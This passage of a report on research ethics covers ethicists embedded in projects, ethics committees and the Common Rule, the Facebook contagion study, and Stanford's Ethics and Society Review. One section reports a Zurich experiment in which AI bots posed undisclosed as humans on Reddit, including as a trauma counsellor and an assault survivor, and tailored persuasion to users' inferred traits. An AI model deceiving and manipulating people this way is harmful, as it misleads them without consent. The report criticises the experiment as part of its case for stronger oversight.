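The Human Brain Project was among the most ambitious attempts to build ethics into a technical programme. The EU launched it in 2013 with a planned budget of more than €1 billion over ten years. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate the human brain on supercomputers.

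The Human Brain Project had a subproject on ethics and society from the start. A group at King's College London studied possible future uses of the research, philosophers at Uppsala University worked on concepts such as consciousness, and the Danish Board of Technology organised public consultations. A team at De Montfort University in Leicester managed ethical compliance. The project also had an advisory board of outside experts, and each scientific subproject had an ethics rapporteur who passed questions between the scientists and the ethicists.

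The ethicists had their clearest influence on data and misuse. They helped write the project's rules for sharing data about human brains. In 2018 they published an opinion on research that armies, police forces or intelligence services might exploit. The EU funded only civil applications, but the ethicists pointed out that others could still put civil results to military use. The project also set up a working group on the problem.

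The ethicists inside the Human Brain Project had limited influence over its direction, which hundreds of neuroscientists publicly disputed in July 2014 in an open letter to the European Commission, threatening to boycott the project. Its leaders had removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core of the project. Critics also considered the plan to simulate a whole brain premature and the management opaque. A mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of Germany's Jülich research centre, agreed with much of this in 2015. It recommended restoring cognitive neuroscience and criticised an arrangement in which the people who allocated money could also receive it. The project replaced its three-member executive committee.

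Reflexivity and inclusion are supposed to address these questions of what a project is for and who decides. But the ethicists had no authority over the scientific plan, and only a revolt by other scientists changed it. The Human Genome Project's ELSI programme had the same limit two decades earlier. Ethicists inside a project also depend on its leaders for access and often for money, which makes challenging those leaders awkward.

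### Asking questions in the laboratory

Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) works on a smaller scale, placing a social scientist or humanities scholar in a laboratory, typically for about twelve weeks. Erik Fisher, now at Arizona State University, developed the method in an engineering laboratory in Colorado in the early 2000s. The visitor meets regularly with researchers as they make decisions and asks what problem or opportunity they face, what they are taking into account, what else they could do and what might follow from each choice.

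Someone building a model to predict dropout might have to decide where to set the threshold for a red label. An ethicist visiting the project could ask why the developer chose that threshold and who would be harmed by a false alarm. The developer might then test another threshold the same afternoon, without needing a committee's approval. Most committees would never hear about the decision.

Fisher reported that the pilot led to changes in experimental set-ups and in safety and environmental practices, and to some new research ideas. A later project funded by the US National Science Foundation extended the method to about 20 laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia. These results show that conversation can alter technical choices. However, the visitors who asked the questions also recorded the effects, and laboratories that admit a humanities scholar for three months are probably more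 open than most. The method also starts after a funder has approved the project, so it is better suited to improving an experiment than to questioning its purpose.

In AI, similar work is often called "embedded ethics". A group that included researchers at the Technical University of Munich proposed in 2020 that ethicists join medical AI development teams at the planning stage and stay throughout. Hankins, in a review of recent articles for the Bassetti Foundation, describes a British example in which social scientists worked with data scientists on software for detecting misinformation. Together they identified points in the model's development where different choices could have led to different outcomes, including harmful ones, and drew up recommendations. The social scientists also worried that their criticism could serve as ethics washing for a technical fix they doubted.

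An ethicist's roles within a project can conflict. Dafna Burema, whose account Hankins also reviews, worked as an in-house AI ethicist and was colleague, researcher and evaluator at once. An ethicist who needs the team's trust as a colleague may have to report, as an evaluator, that its work is flawed. Burema recommends treating the job as anthropological fieldwork, with patience and openness about one's role. That may help with trust, but it gives the ethicist no power if the team disagrees.

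Most evidence on embedding ethicists in research projects comes from people who have done it. They can explain in more detail than a survey could capture how a decision changed. Finding out how often decisions change, and whether the changes last, would require comparing similar teams with and without an ethicist.

### What British researchers said

*Implementing Responsible Innovation*, a British study of how researchers put the idea into practice, reports 14 interviews from summer 2021. The interviewees included three senior academics, eight research fellows and a doctoral student, most of them on 12-month projects. They belonged to two linked research programmes, on trustworthy autonomous systems and the ethical use of personal data.

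All of them considered responsible research very important, unsurprisingly, since both programmes already required a section on it in every proposal. Time was the most prominent obstacle. One researcher said that people accept the hours spent on ethics forms because the forms are compulsory, whereas thinking about outcomes is "not part of your job in a way". Another described the 200-word plan that EPSRC requested as "funding driven" and remembered having to guess what the AREA framework meant because there was no training.

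The researchers also tried to help two of the projects directly. They gave both teams an online self-assessment and ran a workshop using cards that prompt discussion of moral questions. One team, which was studying how to design consumer goods around shared preferences, found the exercises very time-consuming but later judged them worthwhile and said they had helped with its application for ethics approval. The idea of writing a new responsible innovation plan together came too late to affect the project.

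The other team was developing AI to recognise bullying, self-harm and other dangers in posts on an online counselling forum for young people. Discussions about parental consent led the team to change the scope of its data so that it no longer needed any from children under 13. The study concludes that its work had "little immediate impact" on the projects. That seems too modest in this case, because removing young children's data was a concrete change that protected them better than a more elaborate consent form would have.

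The study's main argument is that departments, research hubs and programmes should do more of the work of responsible innovation. A single project is often too short to build relationships with outside groups, while a university is too large to define what responsibility means in a field such as language models. A hub can provide training suited to its field, pay for time before and after a project, and keep the same partners for years. Interviewees also suggested prizes, and one proposed letting a colleague spend a quarter of their working time running regular discussions for a faculty.

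This is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers belonged to the hub they studied and said they wanted to strengthen responsible innovation there. Half of the interviewees came from the two projects the researchers were trying to help, and the study did not compare the hub with departments that lacked its support.

### Objections and replies

Critics often dismiss funders' requirements as box-ticking, and Horizon 2020's narrowed keys provide many examples. The British interviews suggest that making RRI optional would not help, because researchers set aside time for what is required. It would be better for evaluators to score the answers. If they scored a team's plan for handling false alarms, for example, applicants would have a reason to think about it, though some would just get better at writing such plans. The funder would still need to check later what the team did.

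The timing of ethicists' involvement is harder to fix. They usually join a funded project after the team has chosen its question, its data and often its industrial partner. *Implementing Responsible Innovation* points out that research groups move from one project to the next, so a discussion that comes too late for the current grant can shape the following one. This is only a partial solution, because it works only if the same people stay and the first project does no serious harm. It would not have helped students whom an early version of a dropout model had already labelled.

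Most of the successes also depended on goodwill. Both British teams volunteered, and an ethicist in a laboratory can do little if the laboratory's head stops answering questions. Horizon Europe's experts can impose an independent adviser, which solves the problem of access, but researchers may be less candid with an adviser they did not choose. It may work better to have one person help the team day to day and another report to the funder.

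Public engagement can change research when the people consulted have a real chance to influence it. One British interviewee, who worked in digital health, said that advice from a group of patients and members of the public had changed the project's direction. Under Horizon 2020, however, much of what projects called engagement was publicity. Funders could distinguish the two fairly easily by asking each project to name one decision it changed because of what outsiders said, or to explain why it changed none.

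## Research ethics committees

A research ethics committee can often stop a study before it starts, whereas ethicists who join a project can usually only persuade. Universities commonly require the committee's approval for research on people, and many journals reject papers that lacked required approval. However, much AI work is never submitted to a committee.

### The Belmont Report and the Common Rule

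The American system of research ethics committees grew out of a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, in which the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis for 40 years without treating them. The press exposed the study in 1972, and in 1974 Congress set up a national commission in response. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to seek informed consent, beneficence requires them to weigh risks against benefits, and justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

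US federal agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared set of regulations on human-subjects research, in 1991 and revised it in 2017. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Many universities apply its review procedure to all their research, but the rule usually doesn't cover a company that pays for its own experiments on its users.

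An American board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist, and someone with no other tie to the institution. One person can fill the last two places, so a board may have only one outsider. Britain has no equivalent law for university research, and each university sets the rules for its own committees. On British health service committees, at least a third of the members must be lay people.

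### One application, from form to approval

The World Health Organization (WHO) describes a typical application involving AI in *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026). Researchers wanted to know whether a person's voice could reveal depression and suicidal thoughts. They planned to record 25 patients aged 13 to 18 at a psychiatric clinic as they read a text aloud, talked with an interviewer and described their day. A company would then analyse the anonymised recordings with machine learning. WHO does not name the country, but under American rules the application would go through the following steps.

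The researchers first submit a form with their study plan, consent documents, recruitment material and arrangements for storing data. Because the patients are minors, the plan must normally provide for both a parent's permission and the patient's agreement.

Next, the board's staff or chair decides whether the project is human-subjects research, whether an exemption applies, and if not, whether it needs expedited or full review. Expedited review is for listed procedures that carry minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or routine examinations. The chair or another experienced member can approve such a study alone, but only the full board can reject one. Voice recordings are on the list, but a careful chair would probably still send this study to the full board, since some of the patients may be suicidal.

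A full meeting requires a majority of the members, including at least one from outside the sciences. They can approve the study, require changes or refuse it. In the WHO case, the committee asked who would own the diagnostic tool, what would happen to the recordings after training, and whether the algorithm might retain data that could identify a patient. It also asked whether the company could use the results as it liked.

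These were sensible questions, but WHO lists others that the committee could have asked, including whether 25 participants were enough. That question is important because all 25 already had a diagnosis. Researchers could use the recordings at most to study how voices differ among patients, not to test whether the algorithm can tell a depressed teenager from a healthy one.

After approval, American researchers must get the board's consent before they change the study, except to remove an immediate hazard. The board used to review most studies every year, but the 2017 revision ended this requirement for most expedited studies and for any study that has only data analysis left. This is an awkward point to stop reviewing a machine learning study, because the team trains and tests its model during analysis. If the voice model turned out to work badly for girls, the board would have no scheduled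 review at which to learn of it. WHO reports that committees often neglect continuing review for lack of resources, even where rules require it.

### Where AI research drops out

A committee reviewed the voice study because someone had to meet the patients. Most AI research involves no such meeting, and the Common Rule's definition of a human subject then excludes much of it. The definition covers a living person with whom the researcher intervenes or interacts, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses or generates. Information is private if people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing them or that it will not become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is.

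Some projects that meet this definition are still exempt. The first federal regulations, in 1974, had no exemptions, according to a National Academies comparison of successive versions. Current exemptions include research that reuses existing information, if it is publicly available or if the researcher records it without identifiers and does not contact or re-identify anyone. Three invented projects show how these rules work.

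A team might collect a million public posts from a social network and train a model to estimate whether each writer is depressed. Because the team contacts nobody and anyone can read the posts, an ethics board would probably find that the writers are not human subjects. A strict board could argue that the team is generating private information, because a diagnosis inferred from someone's posts is not public even if the posts are. But the board can only make this argument if the team consults it. WHO notes that research on social media data does not need ethics approval in the United Kingdom either, though a university may have its own policy. The Indian Council of Medical Research does require review when researchers use health-related datasets.

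A second team trains a model on a benchmark dataset, a standard collection that researchers use to compare their methods. If the dataset consists of breast scans without names, the work is outside the Common Rule, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that this was still true in April 2026. If it consists of recognisable faces copied from public websites, the exemption for publicly available information probably applies. *FAQs from Applicants*, an archived page from the US National Institutes of Health, explains that the people who drafted this exemption, which is older than the practice of copying faces from websites, had in mind sources such as census data.

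Removing names also protects people less than it once did. WHO warns that outsiders can combine datasets to re-identify someone, and that voice samples and genomes cannot be fully anonymised. The Common Rule requires agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years. A stricter definition would bring more datasets under review, but it would still leave out "non-subjects", the term HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* uses for people whom research puts at risk but who do not count as human subjects.

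The third team runs chatbots that argue with people on a forum without revealing that they are machines. This project clearly involves human subjects, since the team is manipulating what people experience. Harmless behavioural experiments can be exempt from review, but Ohio University's *Exempt Categories revised Common Rule 2019* shows that the exemption does not cover deception unless participants have agreed in advance to be misled. The project therefore needs review, and the board would have to decide whether to waive consent. A company running the same chatbots with its own money would not need the board's approval.

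Under the Common Rule, boards that do review a project "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as research risks. In the voice study, an American board could weigh the danger of a leaked recording, but not the danger that schools or insurers might one day screen teenagers' voices without telling them.

This instruction is sensible because without it, a board could block a study of a welfare programme for fear that the findings would help the programme's opponents. But under the same passage, boards should weigh the importance of the expected knowledge when they judge whether risks are reasonable, so they consider the possible benefits of that knowledge but not its possible harms. The Belmont Report itself had recognised that research can pose risks to society at large.

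### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Facebook's Adam Kramer and two academic co-authors, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand and very slightly more negative words.

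Facebook had not asked these users whether they wanted to take part and did not notify them afterwards. WHO adds that the company may not have had valid consent even under its own data policy at the time. The study counted words and did not use AI, but the gap it exposed applies equally to AI experiments.

No independent committee reviewed the study beforehand. Facebook said it had carried out an internal review, and as a private company it did not have to follow the Common Rule. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its committee did not need to review the project because its researcher had not been "directly engaged in human research" and the data already existed. That reasoning seems inconsistent with the published paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research.

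Each decision could be defended on its own, but together they meant that nearly 700,000 people took part in a psychological experiment that no outsider had examined. Any university could avoid review the same way, by letting a company run the experiment and receiving the data afterwards. WHO warns that partnerships between public institutions and companies may still do this.

Facebook's study had defenders, including Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar and bioethicist, who warned in *Nature* in 2014 that the outcry would lead companies to run such experiments in secret. Companies constantly change what users see to find out what keeps them on a site, and Facebook attracted this much anger only because it published its results. The effect was tiny, but nobody could be sure of that in advance, and a committee could have asked Facebook to exclude minors or to tell people afterwards. Swissinfo reports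 that the company later admitted it had gone about the study in the wrong way.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich submitted a project to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The project comprised four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion, one of which would use chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

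Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' bots posted more than a thousand comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some bots claimed to be a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers found that the bots were three to six times as successful as humans at changing people's minds.

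The forum's volunteer moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over, and they told users on 26 April 2025. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI and automated accounts, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. It is therefore hard to see how the researchers could have followed the committee's third piece of advice and still run the experiment they wanted. Because the committee could only advise, it could leave this conflict to the researchers, whereas a committee with the power to decide would have had to refuse the study or require a different design.

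The researchers also changed the design after the review. According to the moderators, the committee had considered arguments that appealed to people's values. The researchers then switched to arguments tailored to each user, without going back to the committee. A second AI model guessed each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and the bots used these guesses to choose what to say. This made the study considerably more intrusive. An American ethics board would have had to approve such a change in advance.

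The public can learn very little from an ethics committee's approval if researchers may ignore its advice. The Zurich committee's assessments were only recommendations, and the researchers were responsible for their own project, a university spokesperson told the Washington Post (Ho, 2025). Swiss law requires binding approval for research on diseases and the human body, but this project was social science. The university stood by its "approval" but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

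In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explained how she would have judged the application. A study without consent should pose only everyday risks, there should be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the intrusion. The researchers must also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. They need permission from whoever looks after the community, in her view Reddit's moderators, just as they would ask a school's administration before studying its pupils.

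The experiment did badly on these tests. Hurst thought that the fake trauma therapist would probably have taken it out of the low-risk category. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its users, so there was another way to answer at least part of the question. But Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen what the bots would pretend to be. This is a general difficulty with language models because, unlike a questionnaire, the comments they will write do not exist when a committee reviews the study. The committee could ask for a sample, or insist that a person check each comment for specified kinds of content.

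The Zurich researchers argued that people need to know how persuasive AI can be because others could use it to manipulate elections or spread hatred. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, considered the experiment clearly unethical, although they support experiments that researchers conduct openly. The Zurich researchers decided not to publish their results. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments began.

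### The inquiries of 2022 and 2026

The Ada Lovelace Institute had described many of these weaknesses in 2022, in a study with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. The researchers reviewed the literature, held workshops in May 2021 with 42 members of public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts. They identified six challenges:

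1. Many committees lack the money, training and expertise to review AI research, and their members are often unpaid.
2. Their principles assume that a researcher deals directly with a participant.
3. Newer principles written for AI are hard to apply to research, and committees use them inconsistently.
4. Projects with several partners may face several committees with different standards.
5. Committees judge a study in advance, although many harms appear later.
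6. Company committees often keep their procedures and decisions secret.

The workshops took place 18 months before the release of ChatGPT, so the participants were not reacting to current chatbots. They also had an interest in research ethics. Their accounts show how review can fail, but the study did not measure how often committees miss or prevent serious problems.

In July 2026, WHO, with the help of a specialised working group, reached similar conclusions about health research. It too found that review often comes too early, because a team may discover a new use for a dataset halfway through a project and bias may appear only in testing. It also found that review is fragmented. Researchers can now run a study on a social media platform in many countries, with no hospital or university involved in most of them, and it is unclear which committee should review the work in each place. When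 several do, they may give conflicting instructions. WHO suggests that the first committee decide whether others need to be involved, for instance because the risk is more than minimal or a company may later sell the product in their countries.

The third problem is that private companies may not submit their research to an ethics committee. Some want to protect trade secrets or avoid delay, and some do not regard their work as research on humans. WHO gives the example of an American supplier of electronic health records that built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and released it to hospitals. Independent researchers later found that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm for nearly one in five hospital patients. The company disputed the findings but later issued a new version. An ethics committee could have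 asked for a test in an independent hospital before the release, though it might not have caught the error itself.

Like the 2022 study, WHO's report relies on expert judgement and published research rather than an audit of committees' decisions. The biggest difference is that the 2022 study mainly recommended that committees do more, whereas WHO's experts feared that a much wider remit would overwhelm them. The experts preferred to share the work with funders, journals, regulators and the data access committees that control who may use a dataset.

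### Proposed repairs

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended reviewing high-risk projects more than once, for example during data collection and again before publication. This fits the way AI projects develop. In the voice study, a second review could take place after the model's first tests and before the company received the results. In Zurich, a check just before the bots went online might have caught the switch to personalised arguments, but it would have achieved little unless the committee could stop the study. Giving committees that power would be the more important reform wherever their advice is optional.

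Staged review also takes time that volunteer committee members may not have. Committees could save some of it by reviewing a project again only after significant changes, such as a new use of personal data, a new group of participants or a plan to release the model. Other bodies can take over later stages, and some AI conferences already ask about ethics when researchers submit a paper.

Widening a committee's membership takes fewer resources. WHO proposes that committees include at least one person from a group that the research may affect, such as patients or the online workers who label data for AI models. A forum moderator could have told the Zurich committee that the experiment broke the forum's rules. But the other members can easily outvote one outsider, and no single patient or moderator can speak for everyone in the same position. Giving such members a defined right would help, for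 instance the right to refer a study from expedited review to the full committee.

Some researchers want committees to consider environmental effects also. In *Pushing the Limits*, Gold and Purves (2026) found research ethics policies for 22 of the 24 British universities in the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive institutions. Thirteen of the policies mentioned the environment, mostly in vague terms. Gold and Purves propose screening questions to identify projects that use a lot of computing power, and criteria for reviewers to weigh the environmental harm against the expected benefit.

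British universities could adopt this proposal by changing their own policies, and it would bring some AI projects to a committee even if they used no human data. However, the climate effect of one project is small and hard to estimate, and committees have little experience judging it. Gold and Purves warn that researchers may ignore criteria they consider unrealistic. Researchers would probably accept a simple requirement to justify the largest computing jobs more readily than a detailed environmental assessment for everyone. In the United States, Stanford University has kept its ethics board's remit unchanged and created a separate review of societal effects, which it ties to grant money.

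AI could also ease committees' workload by helping researchers submit better applications, which would leave more time for difficult cases. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a tool for social scientists that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A researcher preparing an application enters a proposal, and within about a minute the tool returns a list of likely ethical problems, suggestions for fixing them and a risk score from 1 to 5. The committee still decides on the application.

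Other proposals would have a model assist the reviewers. WHO cites a test in which four language models gave appropriate advice on informed consent but did less well at identifying risks to participants. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones can do. Even with a better model, reviewers may stop thinking for themselves if a machine has already produced an answer, and an applicant can use the same model to remove every phrase that would attract attention. A better tool for spotting problems would also not have changed much in Zurich, where the committee had already spotted the main ones.

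### Do committees already overreach?

Many social scientists think ethics committees already do too much. Critics have complained since the 1960s that committees apply medical rules to work that does not resemble medicine, and they call the spread of review "ethics creep". An anthropologist who spends a year in a village cannot list every conversation in advance, and a signed consent form may frighten the people it is meant to protect. Grohmann, an anthropologist who heads a research ethics committee, takes these complaints seriously. She quotes a former university leader in Austria who said "we trust our academics" to follow the codes of their disciplines.

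The incentives within a committee support the critics' case. People will blame a committee for approving a study that goes wrong, but nobody will notice a useful study that it delayed until the funding ran out. Members therefore have a reason to ask for one more change. The Common Rule's exemptions exist partly to limit such delays, by letting harmless surveys and work on old records proceed without full review. If every project that trains a model on public data lost its exemption, committees would receive many more applications, most of them for low-risk work such as improving how software sorts photographs. WHO accepts that some uses of machine learning are only a more sophisticated form of ordinary statistics and may not need ethics review.

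But trusting academics did not protect the users of r/ChangeMyView. The critics' best examples also concern research in which people know they are talking to a researcher and can walk away. People who unknowingly argue with a bot, or whose posts researchers use a model to search for signs of illness, do not have that choice. A narrower rule could require binding review whenever researchers secretly intervene in people's lives, try to re-identify them, or infer sensitive facts about them as individuals. It would cover the Zurich experiment and the depression model trained on public posts without affecting most work on benchmark datasets. It would cover Facebook's study only if it also applied to companies, which would require new legislation in the United States.

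## Societal review as a condition of grant money

American ethics committees are not allowed to count the long-range effects of research as risks, and much AI research never reaches them. But nearly every academic project needs money, so in 2020 a group at Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), in which a faculty panel considers what a project might do to society before the university's AI institute pays out a grant. The ESR is the most complete trial so far of societal review as a condition of funding.

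The idea for the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) came from a rejected grant application. Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, remarked in an email that ethics committees looked at risks to human subjects but not to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, recalls turning the remark into a proposal in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. They founded the ESR with the political scientist Margaret Levi and the bioethicist David Magnus, and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) agreed to make the review a condition of its grants.

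### From statement to payment

Applicants file an ESR statement of about a page with their grant proposal. The template, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggests addressing each risk in three parts. For example, a team developing an algorithm that senses people's wellbeing might write that employers could use it for surveillance (the risk), that the people being sensed should stay in control (the principle), and that the software will therefore run on the user's own device and keep all data there (the design).

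The ESR included the last two parts because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, and it wanted them to say what they would do about the risk (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*).

HAI then judges the proposals on academic merit and sends the ESR only those it wants to fund. This reduces the panel's workload, but, as in Horizon Europe, a proposal with few risks gains no advantage over a riskier one.

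At least two panel members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. The first panels included anthropologists, historians and doctors as well as computer scientists. Each reader rates their concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases, then either clears a proposal or asks the applicants to respond. The first comments are anonymous to avoid harming relations between colleagues. The ESR's chairs handle the correspondence after that.

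When the exchange ends, the ESR sends HAI its recommendation and HAI releases the money. If the panel and the applicants cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides.

| | American ethics committee | Stanford's ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Risks to the people studied | Risks to society, groups within it and the wider world |
| Trigger | Research on human subjects | Selection for a grant from a participating programme |
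| Timing | Before data collection | After merit review, before payment |
| Sanction | Can stop the study | Can delay the money or advise against funding |
| Later checks | Must approve changes to the study | Planned as part of annual grant reports |

Many researchers at first confused the societal review with the ethics review. In the first year, 14 of 35 statements on smaller grants discussed matters for an ethics committee, such as consent or data security. One team explained how it would keep its robotic assistive device from hurting people in laboratory tests. The template now includes instructions to leave such issues out and to write about what happens after the research leaves the lab.

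### Three projects under review

One team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. Using the examples in the template, the researchers realised that someone could use the same tool to find and develop poisons. According to Stanford HAI (2024), a letter from scholars who run or study the ESR, they first promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought the tool would be so attractive to malicious users that it needed stronger safeguards.

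The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily returned to the ESR, which began to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review clearly made the researchers work harder on the problem, but the letter does not list the safeguards they finally adopted, so the tool may be no safer as a result.

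The outcome is clearer for a project on detecting stress at work. The applicants acknowledged that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting with one of the chairs, the team described how it would protect its data, but still didn't say what should happen once a company sold the technology. The team then committed to explaining the privacy protections, and why they were important, in every paper from the project, and the ESR accepted this. Other engineers may copy a design that a Stanford paper recommends, but an employer can still commission a version without the protections.

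The panel had more effect on the design of an AI tutoring system. The researchers wanted the system to keep students engaged over the long term. Panel members pointed out that it might learn to focus on the students who were easiest to retain and neglect the poorer students who drop out most often. The team committed to testing the system with diverse groups and consulting experts in educational equity throughout the project. The panel also asked whether schools might use the system to replace teachers, and the team agreed to assume that a teacher would always be in the room.

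### The first year's results

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%) to respond to its comments, and three of those ten went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers on the seed grants and received 26 responses, from 23 of the 35 projects. Fifteen respondents (58%) agreed that the ESR had influenced the design of their research, five of them only "somewhat". All 26 were willing to go through the process again, about eight of them only if the funder required it.

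The figures are imprecise because there were so few responses. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the evaluation, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the share who felt some influence. That range accounts for chance but not for differences between respondents and non-respondents. If the ESR made no difference to any of the 12 projects that did not respond, the share across all projects would be about 40%.

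The survey is good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review. Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape, and even researchers whom the panel had asked for more work were willing to go through it again voluntarily. However, HAI already wanted to fund the proposals of everyone surveyed, the ESR went on to support them, and a few respondents said they had applied partly because of the review. Researchers who lost a grant over it might have judged it less favorably.

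The survey is much weaker evidence that the ESR improved the research. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group and no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A researcher who changed a design after reading the panel's comments might have made the same change after talking to a colleague. To test whether the review improves research, HAI could apply it to a random half of its grants and ask experts who don't know which projects were reviewed to compare the original and final research plans.

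Interviews with 16 of the researchers help clarify what "influence" meant. Four could name a concrete change to their project. One team, studying wellbeing in buildings, considered making privacy its main research question after what a member called a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel. Another researcher changed how the project worked with local experts. Six more expected the review to shape their work but were at too early a stage to say how. Five saw no effect. Even a review at the proposal stage can come too late for a project that relies on existing data, and one researcher said the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected.

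The written record, which does not depend on anyone's memory or goodwill, shows that in 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised at least one risk the applicants had not mentioned. Applicants wrote most often about whether their data represented everyone, while the risks the panel most often added were harms to particular groups, such as people too poor to use a new tool. But the panel offered specific ways to reduce a risk in only six projects.

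Several researchers wanted more such help. One complained that the panel had listed issues the team had already considered, without saying how serious it thought they were. The panel had rated its level of concern about every project, but the ESR does not share those ratings with applicants. Sharing them would take no extra work, though applicants might then argue about the rating instead of the risk.

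### Growth and its limits

By November 2024, the date of the latest available totals, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers for AI-related research worth more than $67 million. That is an average of little more than 30 proposals a year, fewer than the 41 it began with.

Its staff also record the risks that come up in each review. Stanford HAI reports these shares of projects:

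| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias in data or results | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening existing inequities | 60% |
| Erosion of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the tool or model | 34% |
| Exclusion of affected communities | 26% |
| Misuse through user error | 23% |

The percentages measure how often a risk came up, not how likely or serious it was. Bias may top the list partly because researchers know how to talk about it and the template prompts them to. The figures still suggest that an ethics committee would miss many risks. One such risk, discussed when a team proposed a tool for diagnosing cancer, was that insurers would use the tool to deny claims.

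Faculty time limits how far the ESR can grow. Magnus has said that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that having staff or postdoctoral researchers screen proposals first could roughly halve the number faculty have to read, because many proposals carry little risk.

In 2021 the founders were talking to other grant programmes at Stanford and hoped that other universities and companies would adopt the process. Guidance for data scientists, such as *Ten simple rules for building and maintaining a responsible data science workflow*, cites the ESR as a model, but citing it takes much less effort than running a review panel. The results published so far all come from one wealthy university, where a dean helped to found the scheme. A university whose faculty have less time, or whose researchers rely on outside grants, might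 find it harder to run.

### Promises nobody has checked

Neither the 2021 evaluation nor the 2024 letter reports whether researchers kept their commitments. The founders planned to ask for updates in annual grant reports, which would be a sensible start, but those updates would also be self-reported. Some promises would be easy to check independently. For example, anyone with a list of the stress-detection team's papers could see whether each one explains the privacy protections.

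Outsiders cannot do this for most projects, because they do not know what the researchers promised. The ESR shares some example statements within Stanford, but the researchers who wrote them do not want them made public. The panel consists of faculty, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community representatives an obvious limitation.

The panel approved all 41 proposals, which could mean that applicants solved every serious problem or that the panel accepted weak solutions. A project on satellite-style "remote sensing" suggests that it sometimes accepted weak ones. The team promised to use its models only for sustainability and argued that authoritarian governments already had the means to build their own. Panel members objected that this did nothing to guarantee against malicious use, but they cleared the project without requiring a reply.

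The panel has little reason to refuse a proposal. HAI has already decided that it wants the research before the panel sees it, and the applicants are colleagues. At least one member wanted to veto several projects, but the founders regard refusal as a last resort and want the panel to act as a coach. Ethics committees seldom reject studies either, and delaying a grant can be enough to make a researcher reconsider. But a panel that has never refused anyone will find it harder to insist on an expensive safeguard.

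Most of the researchers surveyed would give the ESR more power. Twenty of the 26 respondents agreed that it should be able to reject proposals, and only one disagreed. Some interviewees, mainly engineers, had doubts. One feared that funders would start adding a score for social good to the score for scientific merit. Another argued that research with worrying implications may be especially important to do, because someone will eventually do it anyway. A medical researcher questioned how much authority the panel should have when it would not take the blame for a project that went wrong.

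The founders respond to worries about academic freedom by saying that researchers can look for money elsewhere. This is true, but a team can also avoid the review by changing funders. If most funders adopted the same process, it would cover far more research, but researchers could no longer easily find money elsewhere. Funders would then need to publish their criteria and give researchers a right of appeal.

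### What Congress asked of the National Science Foundation

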